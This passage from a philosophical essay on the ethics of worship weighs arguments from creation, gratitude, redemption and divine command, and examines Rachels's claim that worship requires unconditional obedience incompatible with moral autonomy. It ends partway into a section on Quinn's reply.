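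Some people's lives are so bad that living longer does not benefit them. Job cursed the day of his birth. Bayne and Nagasawa say that some lives contain so much pain that we would call parents callous for deliberately creating a child they knew would have such a life. They doubt that a person with such a life has any obligation to worship God. A theist might answer that God cannot have harmed her by creating her, because nobody can compare existence with non-existence, but the same reasoning implies that God cannot have benefited anyone by creating them.

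The philosopher Marilyn McCord Adams offered a better reply. She argued that God has an obligation to make every person's life good on the whole, and that communion with him after death could do this even for people whose earthly lives were horrific. Her proposal will not persuade anyone who doubts that there is an afterlife or that later happiness could make up for such suffering. Even if she is right, people still in agony would be giving thanks for a benefit they have not yet received.

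### From ordinary respect to worship

Bayne and Nagasawa also object that an appeal to creation threatens to "domesticate" worship. People depend on their parents, friends and society, so if dependence on God obliges people to worship him, they should be obliged to worship these others too. Theists can reply that parents only cause a child's existence, while God is its ultimate ground, so he deserves thankfulness of a different order. Bayne and Nagasawa answer that this would still reduce worship to thankfulness and leave out its moral, aesthetic and numinous sides. They conclude that creation can be at most part of the grounds for a duty to worship.

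Their conclusion seems right, but continuity with ordinary attitudes need not be a fault. Swinburne's argument, which moves from handshakes to worship, depends on it. Burling (2018), in *Do we owe God worship?*, develops the half of that argument that concerns what a person is, and treats worship as a form of respect. On his account, as Harris describes it, people have a general obligation to respect excellence, and worship is the extraordinary respect that only maximal excellence merits. Creatures merit more ordinary respect, so nobody has to worship a saint even a little. This also answers Danaher's objection that a strict duty to worship God would have to develop from a looser one, because the looser duty is to show respect.

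Burling's account avoids a difficulty in Crowe's *Reasons for worship* (2007). Crowe argued that God's goodness is so much greater than a good person's that it is no longer the same property. He compared the two, as the early Christian theologian Origen had, to the sun and a flickering candle. Harris reports that Bayne and Nagasawa replied with a dilemma. If the two kinds of goodness are different, it is unclear in what sense God is better than we are. If God's goodness is the same as ours but far greater, Crowe again faces the problem that people do not worship their moral superiors. Burling can accept that the difference is one of degree and say that people respond to lesser goodness with lesser respect.

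The weak point in his account is the word "respect". The respect people owe everyone does not increase with excellence, since a judge owes a fool the same fair hearing as a genius. Respect that does increase with excellence is closer to admiration, and it is less obvious that people have a duty to admire anyone. It is also unclear how either kind of respect, however great, would turn into submission.

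### Gratitude and goodwill

Even a large benefit may not call for gratitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes being grateful *that* something happened from being grateful *to* someone for doing it. A bride can be grateful that it did not rain on her wedding day, which means only that she is glad. Being grateful to someone involves a response to that person, such as wanting her to do well. In Telech's example, Abe is grateful to Miranda for helping him move. Most philosophers hold that people owe gratitude only to an agent who acted intentionally, and many add that the agent must have meant to benefit them. According to Berkovski's *Gratitude, Self-Interest, and Love* (2014), philosophers usually conceive of gratitude as a response to goodwill.

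On the standard view, accidental help does not call for gratitude. Suppose a giant digs a trench to drain the bog where it sleeps, and the water runs into a dry valley. The farmers there have their first good harvest in years, but the giant has never noticed them. They have every reason to be glad that it dug the trench, but on this view they owe it no thanks.

*The Concept of Gratitude in Philosophy and Psychology* questions the standard view and suggests that good intentions may intensify gratitude without being necessary for it, so people could be grateful even for an accidental benefit. Patrick Fitzgerald even thinks the Dalai Lama might have reason to be grateful to the Chinese government for persecuting him, if persecution gave him a chance to become more virtuous. The philosopher Tony Manela replies that the Dalai Lama should appreciate the opportunity without being grateful to those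 who provided it. Manela's description seems more accurate, because the persecutors did nothing for the Dalai Lama's sake. But even if the farmers owe the giant some thanks, the water is not evidence that the giant has a good character.

A being that made the world by accident, while making something else, would be in the same position as the giant. A creator who meant people to live well would be in a different position, although he could not have intended to benefit a particular person before that person existed. But *The Concept of Gratitude in Philosophy and Psychology* also describes a weaker kind of good intention, directed at whoever may turn out to benefit. Someone who leaves money to a school has this intention toward pupils who are not yet born, and a creator could have it toward whoever came to live in his world.

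Now suppose the giant knows about the farmers and waters the valley on purpose, because it eats a third of the grain. People can still owe gratitude to a benefactor who gains from being generous, since most people have mixed motives. But some philosophers, including Roslyn Weiss, argue that a benefit is a loan if it is given so that the benefactor can demand something in return. Daily Philosophy's *What is Gratefulness?* gives the example of a bakery whose generosity to a customer is really meant to help the bakery. If the farmers agreed to the arrangement, they may owe the giant its grain, but they do not owe it devotion.

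The farmers have something to thank the giant for if it would keep the water running even after losing its taste for grain, because that would show some goodwill toward them. If it would let the valley dry up, it cares only about the harvest. The size of the benefit does not settle this, because a giant that cared only about the harvest would still supply a lot of water if it wanted a lot of grain.

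This creates a difficulty for theists who say that God made people in order to be worshipped. A god who gives life and then demands praise in return looks like a lender, and Weiss thinks that demanding a return can cancel gratitude people already owed. Theists can answer with Adams's point that an almighty God has nothing to gain from worship. If God wants it, he must want it for the worshippers' sake, not in return for giving them life.

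God's power raises another doubt, because some philosophers hold that people owe gratitude only when the benefactor made a sacrifice or took a risk, and an almighty being would give up little or nothing. Pittard (2021), in *Worship and the Problem of Divine Achievement*, discusses a parallel problem about praise. If achievement requires doing something one finds difficult, and nothing is difficult for God, it is unclear how his actions could earn him praise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that even God may bear an opportunity cost, since in benefiting some creatures he passes over others. But that seems to be a loss for those creatures rather than for God. Gratitude probably doesn't require sacrifice. A sacrifice shows how much the giver cares, but a rich woman who helps a stranger out of concern deserves thanks even if she never misses the money.

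Berkovski argues that love, a form of goodwill, should require no reward, so it makes no sense to treat gratitude as a proportionate response to it. If he is right, Saadia's principle that favours call for repayment does not apply to a God who acts from love. Believers could still thank God, but their thanks would not be repayment.

### Redemption and debt

Crowe thinks Bayne and Nagasawa overlooked a benefit that is a better ground for worship than creation. He starts from the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, who treated religion as a virtue connected with justice because it gives God what he is due. Crowe adds the Christian belief that God became human so that human beings could share, as far as they are able, in the divine nature. Lancelot Andrewes, a leading Anglican preacher of the early seventeenth century, told his congregation that people receive the fullness of God's bounty at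 Christmas and owe him the fullness of their duty in return. Crowe says that sharing in divinity is surely valuable, even if mere existence may be of doubtful value to some people.

Harris finds the same pattern in Judaism. At the Passover meal, Jews recite that they are obliged to thank and praise God because he brought their ancestors and them out of Egypt. Rabbi Ephraim Solomon of Luntshitz, who died in 1619, noticed that in the first of the Ten Commandments God introduces himself as the one who freed the people from Egypt, not as their creator. He explained this with a saying from the Talmud that it would have been better for a person not to have been created. Since creation was no favour, he thought, God mentioned only the benefits that did oblige the people to worship him. Other commentators read the saying less gloomily, for example as allowing that a righteous person's life can benefit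 her.

Redemption benefits people who already exist, so assessing the benefit does not require comparing their lives with non-existence. But someone who rescues people from a danger he could have prevented deserves less thanks than a passer-by who rescues them. Christians usually reply that human beings brought their condition on themselves by sinning. That reply does not cover the Exodus, because the Israelites had not enslaved themselves.

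Redemption is also too limited to support a duty that holds for everyone. Crowe himself restates the obligation thesis as saying that any being able to worship God is obliged to do so. A creature that had never needed rescuing would be able to worship God but would have no rescue to be grateful for.

*Owing God Worship* argues that people could owe God worship only through a special and contingent relationship. Murphy sees no imperfection in a God who is not owed worship automatically. A rescue or a covenant, such as the one the Bible describes between God and Israel, would be a natural candidate for the basis of such a relationship. Creation would not be, since every creature has a creator just by being a creature.

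### Worship as a human need

Some theists argue that people should worship God because it benefits them. Bayne and Nagasawa reject the threat of punishment as a ground for worship and find it more appealing to compare worship with eating well, exercising or developing one's mind. Augustine wrote in his *Confessions* that human hearts are restless until they rest in God. If God designed people for worship, perhaps they ought to worship him because nothing else can fulfill them.

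Bayne and Nagasawa grant that people may need to worship something, and the presence of religion almost everywhere gives this some support. But such a need does not show that people need to worship God. A person whose restlessness ended when she joined the cult of an emperor would have met it. Theists can say that she would not be truly fulfilled, but they would then have to explain what makes God a better object of worship, probably by appealing to his goodness.

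In *On Whether There Are Grounds for Worship*, Lougheed (2021) defends the view that people have a duty to worship God because doing so is best for them. He holds that people are required to do what is best when, among other conditions, there is a best option and they can identify it. The duty would be to worship God in particular if worshipping him were better for people than worshipping anything else. But this benefit, like the demon's bribe, would give people a reason to worship God without making him worthy of worship. Bayne and Nagasawa's objection that sincere worship should not come from self-interest also still applies, although someone could start worshipping for her own good and later become sincere.

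### Commanded worship

Crowe also suggests that people ought to worship God because he has commanded it. In Deuteronomy God tells the Israelites to love him with all their heart, to fear him and to serve him, and theists regard worship as a way of expressing these attitudes. On a strong version of divine command theory, being obligatory just *is* being commanded by God, so worship is obligatory. On Crowe's weaker version, a morally perfect God always wills what is best, so if he commands worship, it must be part of what is best, and people ought to promote the best. The command is then only evidence that worship is good, and Crowe's argument does not identify what makes it good.

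Bayne and Nagasawa replied that it would be odd, even perverse, to ground worship in commands. Love, admiration and respect are not usually under a person's control, and worshippers seem to respond to God himself rather than to his commands. *Why there is no obligation to love God* (2023) adds the moral objection that nobody should impose intimate relationships on autonomous beings by giving them duties. On this view, someone who does not seek a loving union with God may show a flaw in her character, but she violates no general moral duty. This is a good objection to a duty to love, but it has less force against a duty to bow or give thanks, because those acts need not be intimate.

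Harris defends commanded worship with Jewish sources. The medieval philosopher Maimonides held that people can choose to study and reflect on God, and so bring themselves to love him. The biblical commentator Abraham Ibn Ezra compared obeying the command not to covet to the way a sensible peasant gives up any thought of marrying a princess because he knows it is impossible. Harris also points out that many Jews think of their prayers as at least partly obedience. A parent who prays after the birth of a child may be responding mainly to God, while someone who hurries through the afternoon prayer on a busy day may be responding mainly to the command.

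Brown and Nagasawa argued in 2005 that God cannot make worship obligatory by commanding it. They said that obeying a divine command means doing what it requires because God commanded it, and that nobody can genuinely worship for that reason. Harris answers that people should not always obey a command for its own sake. A hospital visitor who, when thanked by his sick friend, replies that visiting the sick is a divine commandment has missed the point of the visit. This answer suits ethical commands best, but Harris thinks the duty to worship may be a ritual one, like eating unleavened bread at Passover.

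Of the Jewish accounts, Harris prefers one he finds in the twentieth-century rabbi Joseph Soloveitchik. Soloveitchik thought that praying without a command would be brazen, like an ordinary subject walking up to a great king and asking for things. On this account, God's command gives people both permission and a duty to approach him, and it makes room for their fears and needs. Harris contrasts this with the view of Yeshayahu Leibowitz, another twentieth-century Jewish thinker, who held that a person who prays spontaneously because she is in trouble is serving herself and not God. Harris finds this view too bleak, partly because Leibowitz struggles to explain why the fixed Jewish prayers contain so many requests.

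Soloveitchik's account may explain why Jews are obliged to pray, but it does not explain what makes God worthy of prayer. Approaching God without permission is presumptuous only if God is already far above the person who approaches. A minor official could forbid people to speak to him and later order them to praise him, but that would not give them a reason to revere him. Soloveitchik also holds that God's claim on a person is total, so that in prayer she offers her whole self, and a being would need very great authority to demand that.

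## Unconditional obedience

Soloveitchik thought that God's claim on a person who prays is total. Rachels (1971), in *God and Human Attitudes*, agreed that a being would need a total claim on people's obedience to be worthy of worship, but he argued that no being could have one. If he is right, nobody needs to examine power, excellence, creation and benefit one at a time, because nothing at all could make a being worthy of worship. Rachels revised the argument in 1997 as *God and Moral Autonomy*, and it runs roughly as follows:

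1. If any being is God, that being must be a fitting object of worship.
2. No being could be a fitting object of worship, because worshippers have to give up their role as autonomous moral agents.
3. Therefore no being could be God.

Most theists accept that God must be worthy of worship, so the dispute is mainly about the second premise, which combines two claims. One is that worship commits a person to unconditional obedience, meaning that she must do whatever the being commands, even against her own judgment. The other is that nobody can make this commitment and remain an autonomous moral agent. Much of the published debate is about autonomy, but the argument also fails if worship does not require unconditional obedience.

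### Findlay's disproof

The philosopher J. N. Findlay had already tried to disprove God's existence by asking what worship requires. He published his argument in 1948 as "Can God's Existence be Disproved?" and later explained it in the lecture *Religion and Its Objects*. He had meant to call the article a disproof but softened the title to avoid offence.

Findlay describes worship as "complete unconditional self-dedication". He thinks emotions have built-in standards. Fear of something weak and harmless, for example, is out of place and tends to fade when the frightened person sees what the thing is like. People can worship wood and stone only by crediting them with hidden marvels. Findlay concludes that worship, by its own standards, calls for an object that nothing could surpass, that is the source of every other good, and that could not have failed to exist.

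In the 1948 article, Findlay combined this with a view then common among philosophers, that necessity belongs only to relations between concepts or to rules of language. On this view a triangle must have three sides, but there need not be any triangles. Nothing exists necessarily, so nothing could be an adequate object of worship. Findlay later noticed that the argument also works in reverse. A being that exists necessarily if it exists at all cannot happen not to exist, so if such a being is possible, it exists. By the time of the lecture he tentatively accepted that such a being was possible.

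Like Findlay, Rachels argues that nothing could meet the demands of worship, but he thinks the obstacle is moral, so a believer cannot escape it by adopting a different theory of necessity. He also means something more specific by unconditional devotion, which for him includes a promise to obey. Findlay thought that an adequate object of worship need not be a personal God, and might be a way, a state, or even an emptiness like the Tao. A person could dedicate herself to a way without reservation, but a way cannot give her orders. If Findlay is right, someone can be unconditionally devoted to something without promising to obey it.

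### Worship as a role

Rachels approaches worship through an imaginary pacifist called McBlank, who was jailed for refusing to fight in the Second World War and again for protesting against nuclear weapons. He later opposed the wars in Vietnam and the Gulf. McBlank knows the same facts about war as everyone else. For most people these facts stay in the background, but they have changed the whole pattern of McBlank's life. They have also led him to see himself as an opponent of militarism, just as he sees himself as a father or a musician.

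Rachels thinks a worshipper's beliefs about God work in the same way. She believes that an all-powerful, all-wise creator made her to return his love and keep his laws. She therefore tries to find out what he wants, and she sees hardships as tests or punishments. Above all, she thinks of herself as God's child, whose conduct honours or dishonours her father. In the 1971 version, Rachels cites Geach as a believer who thinks his faith requires him to act very differently from other people.

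Ludwig Wittgenstein denied that religious statements report facts in the ordinary sense. On his view, a person who expects a Last Judgment and a person who does not are living by different pictures, and they need not be contradicting each other. Rachels replies that most believers would think the sceptic had contradicted them. People who lose their faith also commonly say that their former beliefs were false. Rachels's argument depends on this reply, because if talk of God's authority only expressed a way of life, it would make little sense to ask whether any being could have that authority.

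Rachels then asks what people are doing when they worship, beyond outward acts such as singing or drinking wine, and compares worship with the investiture of an English prince. The prince kneels, the queen crowns him, and he swears to be her liege man. If the custom were for her to break an egg into his palm, that would do as well. The ceremony makes him a prince, and he accepts the duties of the role, including complete loyalty to the queen. Similarly, Rachels says, people who worship accept the role of God's child, whether they sing, count beads or dance.

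On this account praise is secondary. It is the honour due to someone in God's position, like a subject's homage to a king. The worshipper must be humble because she takes the lower position, and two beings cannot worship each other unless one of them is mistaken about its status. Rachels adds that the account also covers Satan-worship, in which a person accepts the role of Satan's servant.

None of this implies unconditional obedience. McBlank's role dominates his life, but he takes orders from nobody, and doing so would make him a worse pacifist. Spouses can be wholly committed to each other without either having to do whatever the other says. If God's child must obey without limit, the reason must be something special about that role.

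### Two stories about Abraham

Rachels looks for this special feature by asking what would violate the role. A prince violates his role by putting his own interests before the queen's, and a father by neglecting his children. For the role of God's child, Rachels turns to Abraham.

In the first story, God tells Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac. Abraham builds an altar, ties Isaac to it and is about to kill him when God intervenes. Rachels asks how Abraham could have failed this test, and the obvious answer is by disobeying. The command went against his wishes and his sense of right, and he passed by putting it above both.

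In the second story, God plans to destroy Sodom and Gomorrah for their wickedness. Abraham persuades him to spare them if fifty righteous people live there, then bargains the number down to ten. Rachels admits this Abraham is far less servile, but points out that he apologises as he bargains and asks God not to be angry. Rachels takes this to show that Abraham knows there is something deeply inappropriate about bargaining with God.

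Geach thought it insane to defy God because nobody could gain by it. Rachels makes the stronger claim that defying God is inconsistent with recognising him as God. He argues that "God" is a title, like "king" or "president of the United States", not a name. It was not a truth of logic that Richard Nixon could veto legislation, but it is a truth of logic that he could if he was president. Likewise, whoever holds the title "God" must be perfectly wise and good. Calling someone king grants him some claim on one's allegiance, and Rachels thinks calling a being God grants him an unlimited one. He agrees with Albert Camus that a person who judges God morally kills God in his own heart, because he no longer thinks of that being as God.

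The comparison with titles cannot show that God's claim to obedience is unlimited. Suppose a nation believes that its president may do anything he likes, and a court then convinces everyone that no office could carry such power. People would conclude that presidents have less authority than they had thought, not that they had never had a president. Similarly, a theist who came to believe that no being could have an unlimited claim on her could conclude that God's authority has limits.

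The title also matters only to people who apply it. A Greek sailor who sacrificed to Poseidon need not have thought that Poseidon's orders overrode those of every other god. If worship required granting a god an unlimited claim to obedience, few polytheists could have worshipped any of their gods, which is hard to believe.

### Total submission

Scott Aikin defended a similar view in "The Problem of Worship" (2010). According to Ruloff's *Moral Autonomy and Unconditional Submission to God* (2025), Aikin holds that worshippers must trust God more than anyone else, accept complete dependence on him and obey him unconditionally, and that resisting a command is a sin as well as a failure of obedience. A blogger at Philosophical Disquisitions (2011) finds Rachels's argument simpler than Aikin's, because Rachels does not have to explain why none of God's properties would make him worthy of worship.

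Ruloff calls the view he finds in both philosophers the Total Submission Thesis. Under this thesis, a worshipper must set aside her own beliefs and moral convictions and automatically do whatever God commands at the time he specifies. Ruloff uses the thesis to restate the argument. If God is worthy of worship, then anyone who worships him believing that he is worthy must obey him automatically, and so must give up her moral autonomy. Nobody has to give that up, so God is not worthy of worship.

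Ruloff defends the step from total submission to the loss of autonomy, and he concludes that any account of worship that includes the thesis undermines autonomy. He also calls the whole argument sound, but it is sound only if the thesis is true, and he does not argue for the thesis.

The thesis conflates several things that a worshipper might be forbidden to do, as does Rachels when he says that God is not to be "judged, challenged, defied, or disobeyed". A soldier, for example, can challenge an order and then carry it out. Ruloff contrasts worship with ordinary deference, in which people can always ask for reasons. A man can ask his doctor why he should stop smoking, and a convict can ask the judge to justify the sentence. The patient may ignore the doctor's advice after hearing the reasons, but the convict still has to serve the sentence. Like the judge, God could allow people to question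 him and still require them to obey.

"Unconditional" is ambiguous too. Choo (2022), in *Can a worship-worthy agent command others to worship it?*, allows that the concept of worship may require unconditional obedience, but points out that a person obeys God only as long as she judges him worthy of worship. Ruloff finds this reply baffling, because he cares about whether someone who has already submitted can ask God for a justification.

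A vow of obedience can have no exceptions while it lasts and still leave the person who made it free to end it. A nun might vow to obey her abbess in everything, but leave the convent if she lost her faith in the order. Rachels seems to give his worshipper a similar way out. When he considers the objection that a perfectly good God would command only what is right, he says that a command she judges wrong gives her good reason to withhold the title "God" from whoever issued it. This way out may or may not be enough for moral autonomy, but it means that she has not promised to obey a particular being whatever he turns out to be like.

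The obedience premise also does not imply that worshippers always obey. *Worship and Moral Autonomy* (1988) interprets Rachels as holding that being someone's worshipper depends partly on how it is appropriate to respond to that person's commands. On this reading, Jonah is no counterexample, because he is a worshipper who is failing in his role. He runs away from God's order to preach in Nineveh, but while fleeing he tells the ship's crew that he fears the God of heaven.

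*Worship and Moral Autonomy* also mentions that Philip Quinn, an early critic of Rachels, later described the obligation to obey God as a special religious obligation. If it is not a moral obligation, a worshipper could acknowledge it and still wonder what she ought to do when it conflicts with morality. Rachels rules this out, because he says the role of worshipper takes priority over all her other roles. But the comparison with other roles does not support that claim, since a prince or a husband has other roles that sometimes come first.

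### Arguing with God

The Sodom story is a harder case for Rachels than he admits. Abraham asks whether the judge of all the earth will not do right, so he already has some idea of what is right and expects God to live up to it. God accepts each lower number Abraham proposes and never rebukes him. Abraham does speak humbly, but people can speak humbly to a king while objecting to his plans. His humility suggests he knows how far below God he is, not that he thinks God's servants should keep quiet.

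When the Israelites worship a golden calf, God tells Moses to leave him alone so that he can destroy them. Moses pleads for them instead, and God relents. Psalm 44 accuses God of selling his people for nothing and hiding his face from them, although they have kept his covenant. People have sung and recited this psalm in worship, making the accusation part of the service. In a story in the Talmud, a voice from heaven takes sides in a legal dispute, and Rabbi Joshua answers that the law is not in heaven. God laughs and says that his children have defeated him.

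These examples count heavily against the view that worshippers may not challenge God and Ruloff's view that they cannot ask him for reasons. They are weaker evidence against a duty to ultimately obey him. God gives Abraham no order to disobey at Sodom. Some readers take God's words to Moses as an invitation to plead, and the psalmist insists that the people have been faithful. Rabbi Joshua thinks he is following the law God gave. A defender of the obedience premise could accept all these protests and say that God permits them.

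This defence is possible, but it requires giving up much of Rachels's picture of worship as "total subservience". Abraham and Moses both appeal to reasons that they expect God to respect, and God changes his plans, or at least agrees to terms. A tradition that honours both men for this does not require worshippers to put aside their moral judgment. But it also honours Abraham for being willing to kill Isaac, so the Bible does not clearly support either side.

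### Praise and communion

Many descriptions of worship leave obedience out. Choo analyses the worshipper's state of mind as a combination of gratitude, praise, awe, reverence, love and the belief that the object of worship is maximally great. Obedience is also missing from Bayne and Nagasawa's cluster of attitudes and from Adams's account of a worship service as communion with God.

Choo cites C. S. Lewis, who thought that praise completes the enjoyment of a thing, which is why lovers keep telling each other how beautiful they are. Choo also cites Andrew Loke, who compared worship to leaping up and shouting when one's football team scores, since a fan who had to sit still would enjoy the goal less. Choo then describes Joshua Cockayne and David Efird's view that worship is a way of getting to know God. They use Eleonore Stump's example of Mary, who has grown up alone in a room with access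 to any fact about the world. Mary may know that her mother loves her, but she learns something new when they meet.

Neither the football fan nor Mary has promised to obey anyone. Neither is worshipping, so these comparisons prove little by themselves, but they show that people can value praise and personal acquaintance for reasons unrelated to obedience. Someone who sings because she delights in God's goodness could value praise for such a reason too.

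Rachels would answer that praise becomes worship only when it is homage from an inferior to a superior. He says we can understand this superiority on the model of positions in a social system, though he grants that its nature is problematic. Obedience enters his account here because people in higher positions usually have authority over those below them. Superior excellence does not by itself give someone such authority. A beginner does not have to obey the greatest living pianist. Murphy's doubts about whether God's perfections give him authority support this point. If excellence makes God worthy of worship, a worshipper could acknowledge that he is immeasurably greater than she is without settling whether he may command her.

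A better argument for linking worship and obedience is that disobedience can make worship seem insincere. If a woman sings every week that God is perfectly wise and good but ignores everything she believes he has told her to do, it is natural to doubt that she means what she sings, just as we would doubt a patient who calls her doctor the best in the world but never takes his advice. But this argument makes obedience a matter of trust. A patient who trusts her doctor follows his advice because she thinks it is good, and she can stop if she finds out that he is drunk.

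The philosopher Alexander Pruss says that if God simply knows what is best for us, his commands are evidence of what we already have reason to do, but they do not give us a reason to act out of obedience. Pruss thinks that God's will also has the authority to give us such a reason, but he treats this as a thesis that needs its own argument. If recognising that God was worthy of worship already meant recognising his unlimited authority, no separate argument would be necessary.

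Some definitions of worship centre on obedience or submission, including Lepojärvi's and, on the stricter reading, the Warmkes'. Plausibly, some people promise unconditional obedience when they worship and others do not. If worship is a cluster concept, as Bayne and Nagasawa think, both practices can be clear cases of it.

### A God who issues no commands

Rachels argues that a worshipper commits herself to giving up her role as a moral agent if God requires it, even if God tells people only to follow their own consciences. Such a God would never order anyone to act against her own judgment, so it might seem that people could worship him and remain autonomous. Rachels replies that the worshipper would still have made the commitment, because God's asking for nothing more would be only a contingent fact.

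This is a good reply if worship includes a commitment to obey. A person who enlists in peacetime has promised to fight, even if no war ever comes. The same reply works against Choo's suggestion that God could leave people room for judgment by giving only a few general commands, such as a command to help the poor. Such commands leave people more decisions of their own, but anyone who has promised to obey whatever God commands is still bound by that promise. Choo recognises that Rachels and Aikin might not be satisfied, because even a general command could conflict with what someone believes is right.

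Rachels's reply does not show, however, that worship includes such a commitment. He takes this from his account of the worshipper's role, so a person who worships by praising God could say that she never made the commitment. It is also unclear whether God's restraint would be merely contingent. If a being's goodness made it impossible for him to demand that people give up their moral agency, they would be promising to obey a demand he could never make. The question would not arise for something like the Tao, which cannot command anything.

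The reply is also ambiguous, and *Worship and Moral Autonomy* points out a similar ambiguity in Quinn's discussion of commands to relinquish moral autonomy. God might tell someone to stop being a moral agent altogether, or to do one act that an autonomous agent would not do. Abraham received the second kind of order. He still had to decide whose voice he was hearing, and he went on making moral decisions afterwards. Rachels would say that Abraham had given up his autonomy when it mattered most. This may be right, but he gave up less than the word "abandonment" suggests.

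### Worthy of worship, but never to be worshipped

According to another objection, worship does conflict with moral agency, but the conflict has no bearing on whether a being deserves worship. Mrs Brown may be worthy of a marriage proposal even though she is already married and so nobody should propose to her. Seaman Jones may be worthy of a medal even though there are reasons not to give him one. Similarly, a being might be worthy of worship even though people should love, respect and honour him without worshipping him, because worship would interfere with their lives as moral agents.

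Rachels answers that it would be right to propose to Mrs Brown or to decorate Seaman Jones in other circumstances. But if his earlier arguments are sound, no one should worship anything in any circumstances, and he concludes that the concept of a fitting object of worship is then empty.

The conclusion does not follow so easily. Many people think that a torturer deserves to suffer what he inflicted on his victims, and also that nobody may ever torture anyone. They may be wrong about what he deserves, but they are not contradicting themselves. If this view is coherent, a person can deserve a treatment that it would always be wrong to give him. How morally bad it is to hold an attitude also seems, like the demon's bribe, to be separate from whether the attitude fits its object.

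Rachels can give a stronger answer. He holds that to call a being worthy of worship is to recognise its "unqualified claim on our obedience". If no being could have such a claim, worship would always attribute to its object a claim it lacked. Worship would then be unfitting in the same way as fear of a harmless moth, and the moral objection to it would no longer be separate from the question of whether it is fitting. Mrs Brown's marriage does not make her any less admirable, but a God without an unlimited claim would lack the feature that worship ascribes to him. This answer depends on the premise that worship ascribes such a claim, so it has no force against people who worship God only for his excellence.

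### If worship does not entail obedience

Without the obedience premise, Rachels has no argument that God cannot exist, because God could be worthy of a kind of worship that lets people keep their own judgment. He still has an argument that no being could be worthy of unconditional obedience. If it succeeds, it counts against Aikin's all-or-nothing worship and against any believer who admires Abraham for being ready to kill Isaac simply because God told him to. It would also apply to people who worship nothing, such as a party member who has resolved to carry out whatever the leader orders.

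A theist could restore the argument against God's existence by insisting that God must have unlimited authority, whether or not people acknowledge it when they worship. Some theists would, but Murphy's doubts about authority show that a theist does not have to. A God without unlimited authority could still be a perfect being, and people could still have excellent reasons to follow his advice.

Rachels also says that even if people were sure that an all-powerful and all-wise being existed, they could question whether it had an unlimited claim on their obedience. This seems right even if worship and obedience are separate. Such a being might deserve awe for its power and, if it was honest, trust for its knowledge, but people would still need another reason to promise to do whatever it said.

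Some believers say they would refuse to kill their own children even if God commanded it, and that they are sure he never would. On Rachels's account, they withhold something that worship demands. On accounts centred on praise or communion, they may be worshipping as fully as anyone else.

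## Moral autonomy

Even if worship includes a promise of unconditional obedience, Rachels still needs his other claim, that nobody can make this promise and remain an autonomous moral agent. Whether that claim is true depends on what autonomy is and how much the worshipper promises.

### A law one gives oneself

Rachels takes his idea of autonomy from a tradition he traces from Plato to Kant. Laws and customs come to a person from outside, but she imposes moral principles on herself, and if she breaks them she feels what Kant called "self-contempt and inner abhorrence". An autonomous person acts on principles she can approve when she reflects on them. If she decides to follow someone else's directions whatever they are and whatever her conscience tells her, in Rachels's view she has stopped thinking morally altogether. He thinks this is so whether the directions come from the law, the customs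 of her society or Jehovah.

Kant thought that people give themselves the moral law by working it out through reason, much as they might work out a proof, and do not choose what it requires. He thought that every rational being can find this law and that it applies whatever a person wants. By contrast, a rule about weeding the garden, to use an example from Robson (1995), *Divine command theory and the foundations of ethics*, applies only to someone who wants to be rid of the weeds. Someone who simply follows her strongest desire is not autonomous in Kant's sense.

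Autonomy does not require people to decide everything alone. Rachels allows a person to ask for moral advice, and to follow it blindly if she is too ignorant, inexperienced or short of time to form a reasonable judgment. But he rules out following advice blindly as a general way of living, or abandoning her own best judgment when she is reasonably confident of it.

Jeffrie Murphy (1987), in *Kantian Autonomy and Divine Commands*, thinks that Rachels's argument assumes what it should prove. He considers three meanings of autonomy. An autonomous person might do whatever she wants, or whatever she judges rational, however carelessly she judges. Obedience to God obviously conflicts with autonomy in either of these senses, but neither is worth defending and neither is Kant's. More plausibly, an autonomous person decides what she ought to do from the best moral reasons available to her, and acts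 on that decision. Divine command theorists think that God's commands make acts right, so for them a command from God is the best possible moral reason, and they can obey it autonomously.

This reply works well for someone who has thought about the matter and concluded that God's commands are the best reasons she has. It works less well for someone who has promised not to think about it again, because the reasons available to her can change, for example if she discovers that a voice she took for God's was a fraud. Jeffrie Murphy also admits that he has not defended divine command theory itself, and that a believer would need persuasive reasons to accept it. She would have to assess those reasons with whatever moral judgment she already had.

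### Recognising that God is good

A simpler reply is that a perfectly good God commands only what is right, so a person who obeys him never fails in her moral responsibilities. Robert Oakes thought in 1972 that this reply refuted Rachels's argument. But doing what is right is not enough for autonomy. If a hypnotist always steered a woman toward the right act, she would do nothing wrong but would not be governing herself.

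Rachels gives a different answer, about how worshippers could know that God is good. Only a perfectly good being qualifies for the title "God", so people have to judge, among other things, whether a being's commands are right before they can recognise it as God. They cannot then give up their judgment on the ground that God has spoken.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Command Theory* describes a similar argument by the philosopher Kai Nielsen. If a believer cites the Bible, the life of Jesus or the good in the world as evidence that God is good, she is using a standard of goodness she already had. If she instead says that "God is good" is true by definition, as "bachelors are unmarried" is, she needs to know what goodness is before she can call anyone God. Even Geach holds that people must know lying is bad before they can trust a revelation.

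This part of the argument is sound. It does not show that morality is independent of God, as Nielsen thought it did, because people can recognise good things without knowing what ultimately makes them good. It also does not show that a good God would have nothing to teach anyone. Alasdair MacIntyre argued, in a passage that Robson quotes, that a person who can judge whether a divine command is right does not need the command. MacIntyre concluded that "each of us is his own moral authority".

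His conclusion would follow only if people could judge every command as well as they can judge some. People once had to rely on their own sense of hot and cold to tell whether a thermometer worked, and nobody would have trusted one that rose in the snow. But a tiled floor feels colder than the rug beside it, and when a thermometer shows that they are the same temperature, people believe the thermometer. Similarly, a believer might find that God was right in every case she could check, and then trust him over herself in a difficult one.

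Rachels says something close to this in a footnote. Nobody could examine everything God does, so nobody could be certain that he was perfectly good. But someone who had seen many good things about him and no evil ones would be justified in accepting that he was. Further observations would confirm or disconfirm the hypothesis in the usual way. On this view, a command that seems wrong is evidence against God's goodness, but the believer has to weigh it against everything else she knows. If she has excellent evidence that God is good, it may be most reasonable to conclude that she has misjudged the command.

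Rachels's reply is therefore too strong if it means that any command a believer judges wrong disqualifies the commander. But it does show that her trust depends on evidence. A thermometer that reads 40 degrees in a snowdrift is broken, however well it worked before. A believer who trusts God because of his record can keep trusting him when some of his commands seem wrong to her, but she cannot consistently promise to trust him whatever he commands.

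### Quinn on commands that seem wrong

Quinn (1975) gave the most detailed reply to Rachels in the early debate. *Religious Obedience and Moral Autonomy* aimed to show that Rachels's argument was unsound and that the puzzle behind it could be solved fairly easily. Roberts sets out the steps in *Essays in the Philosophy of Religion*, a review of Quinn's collected papers.

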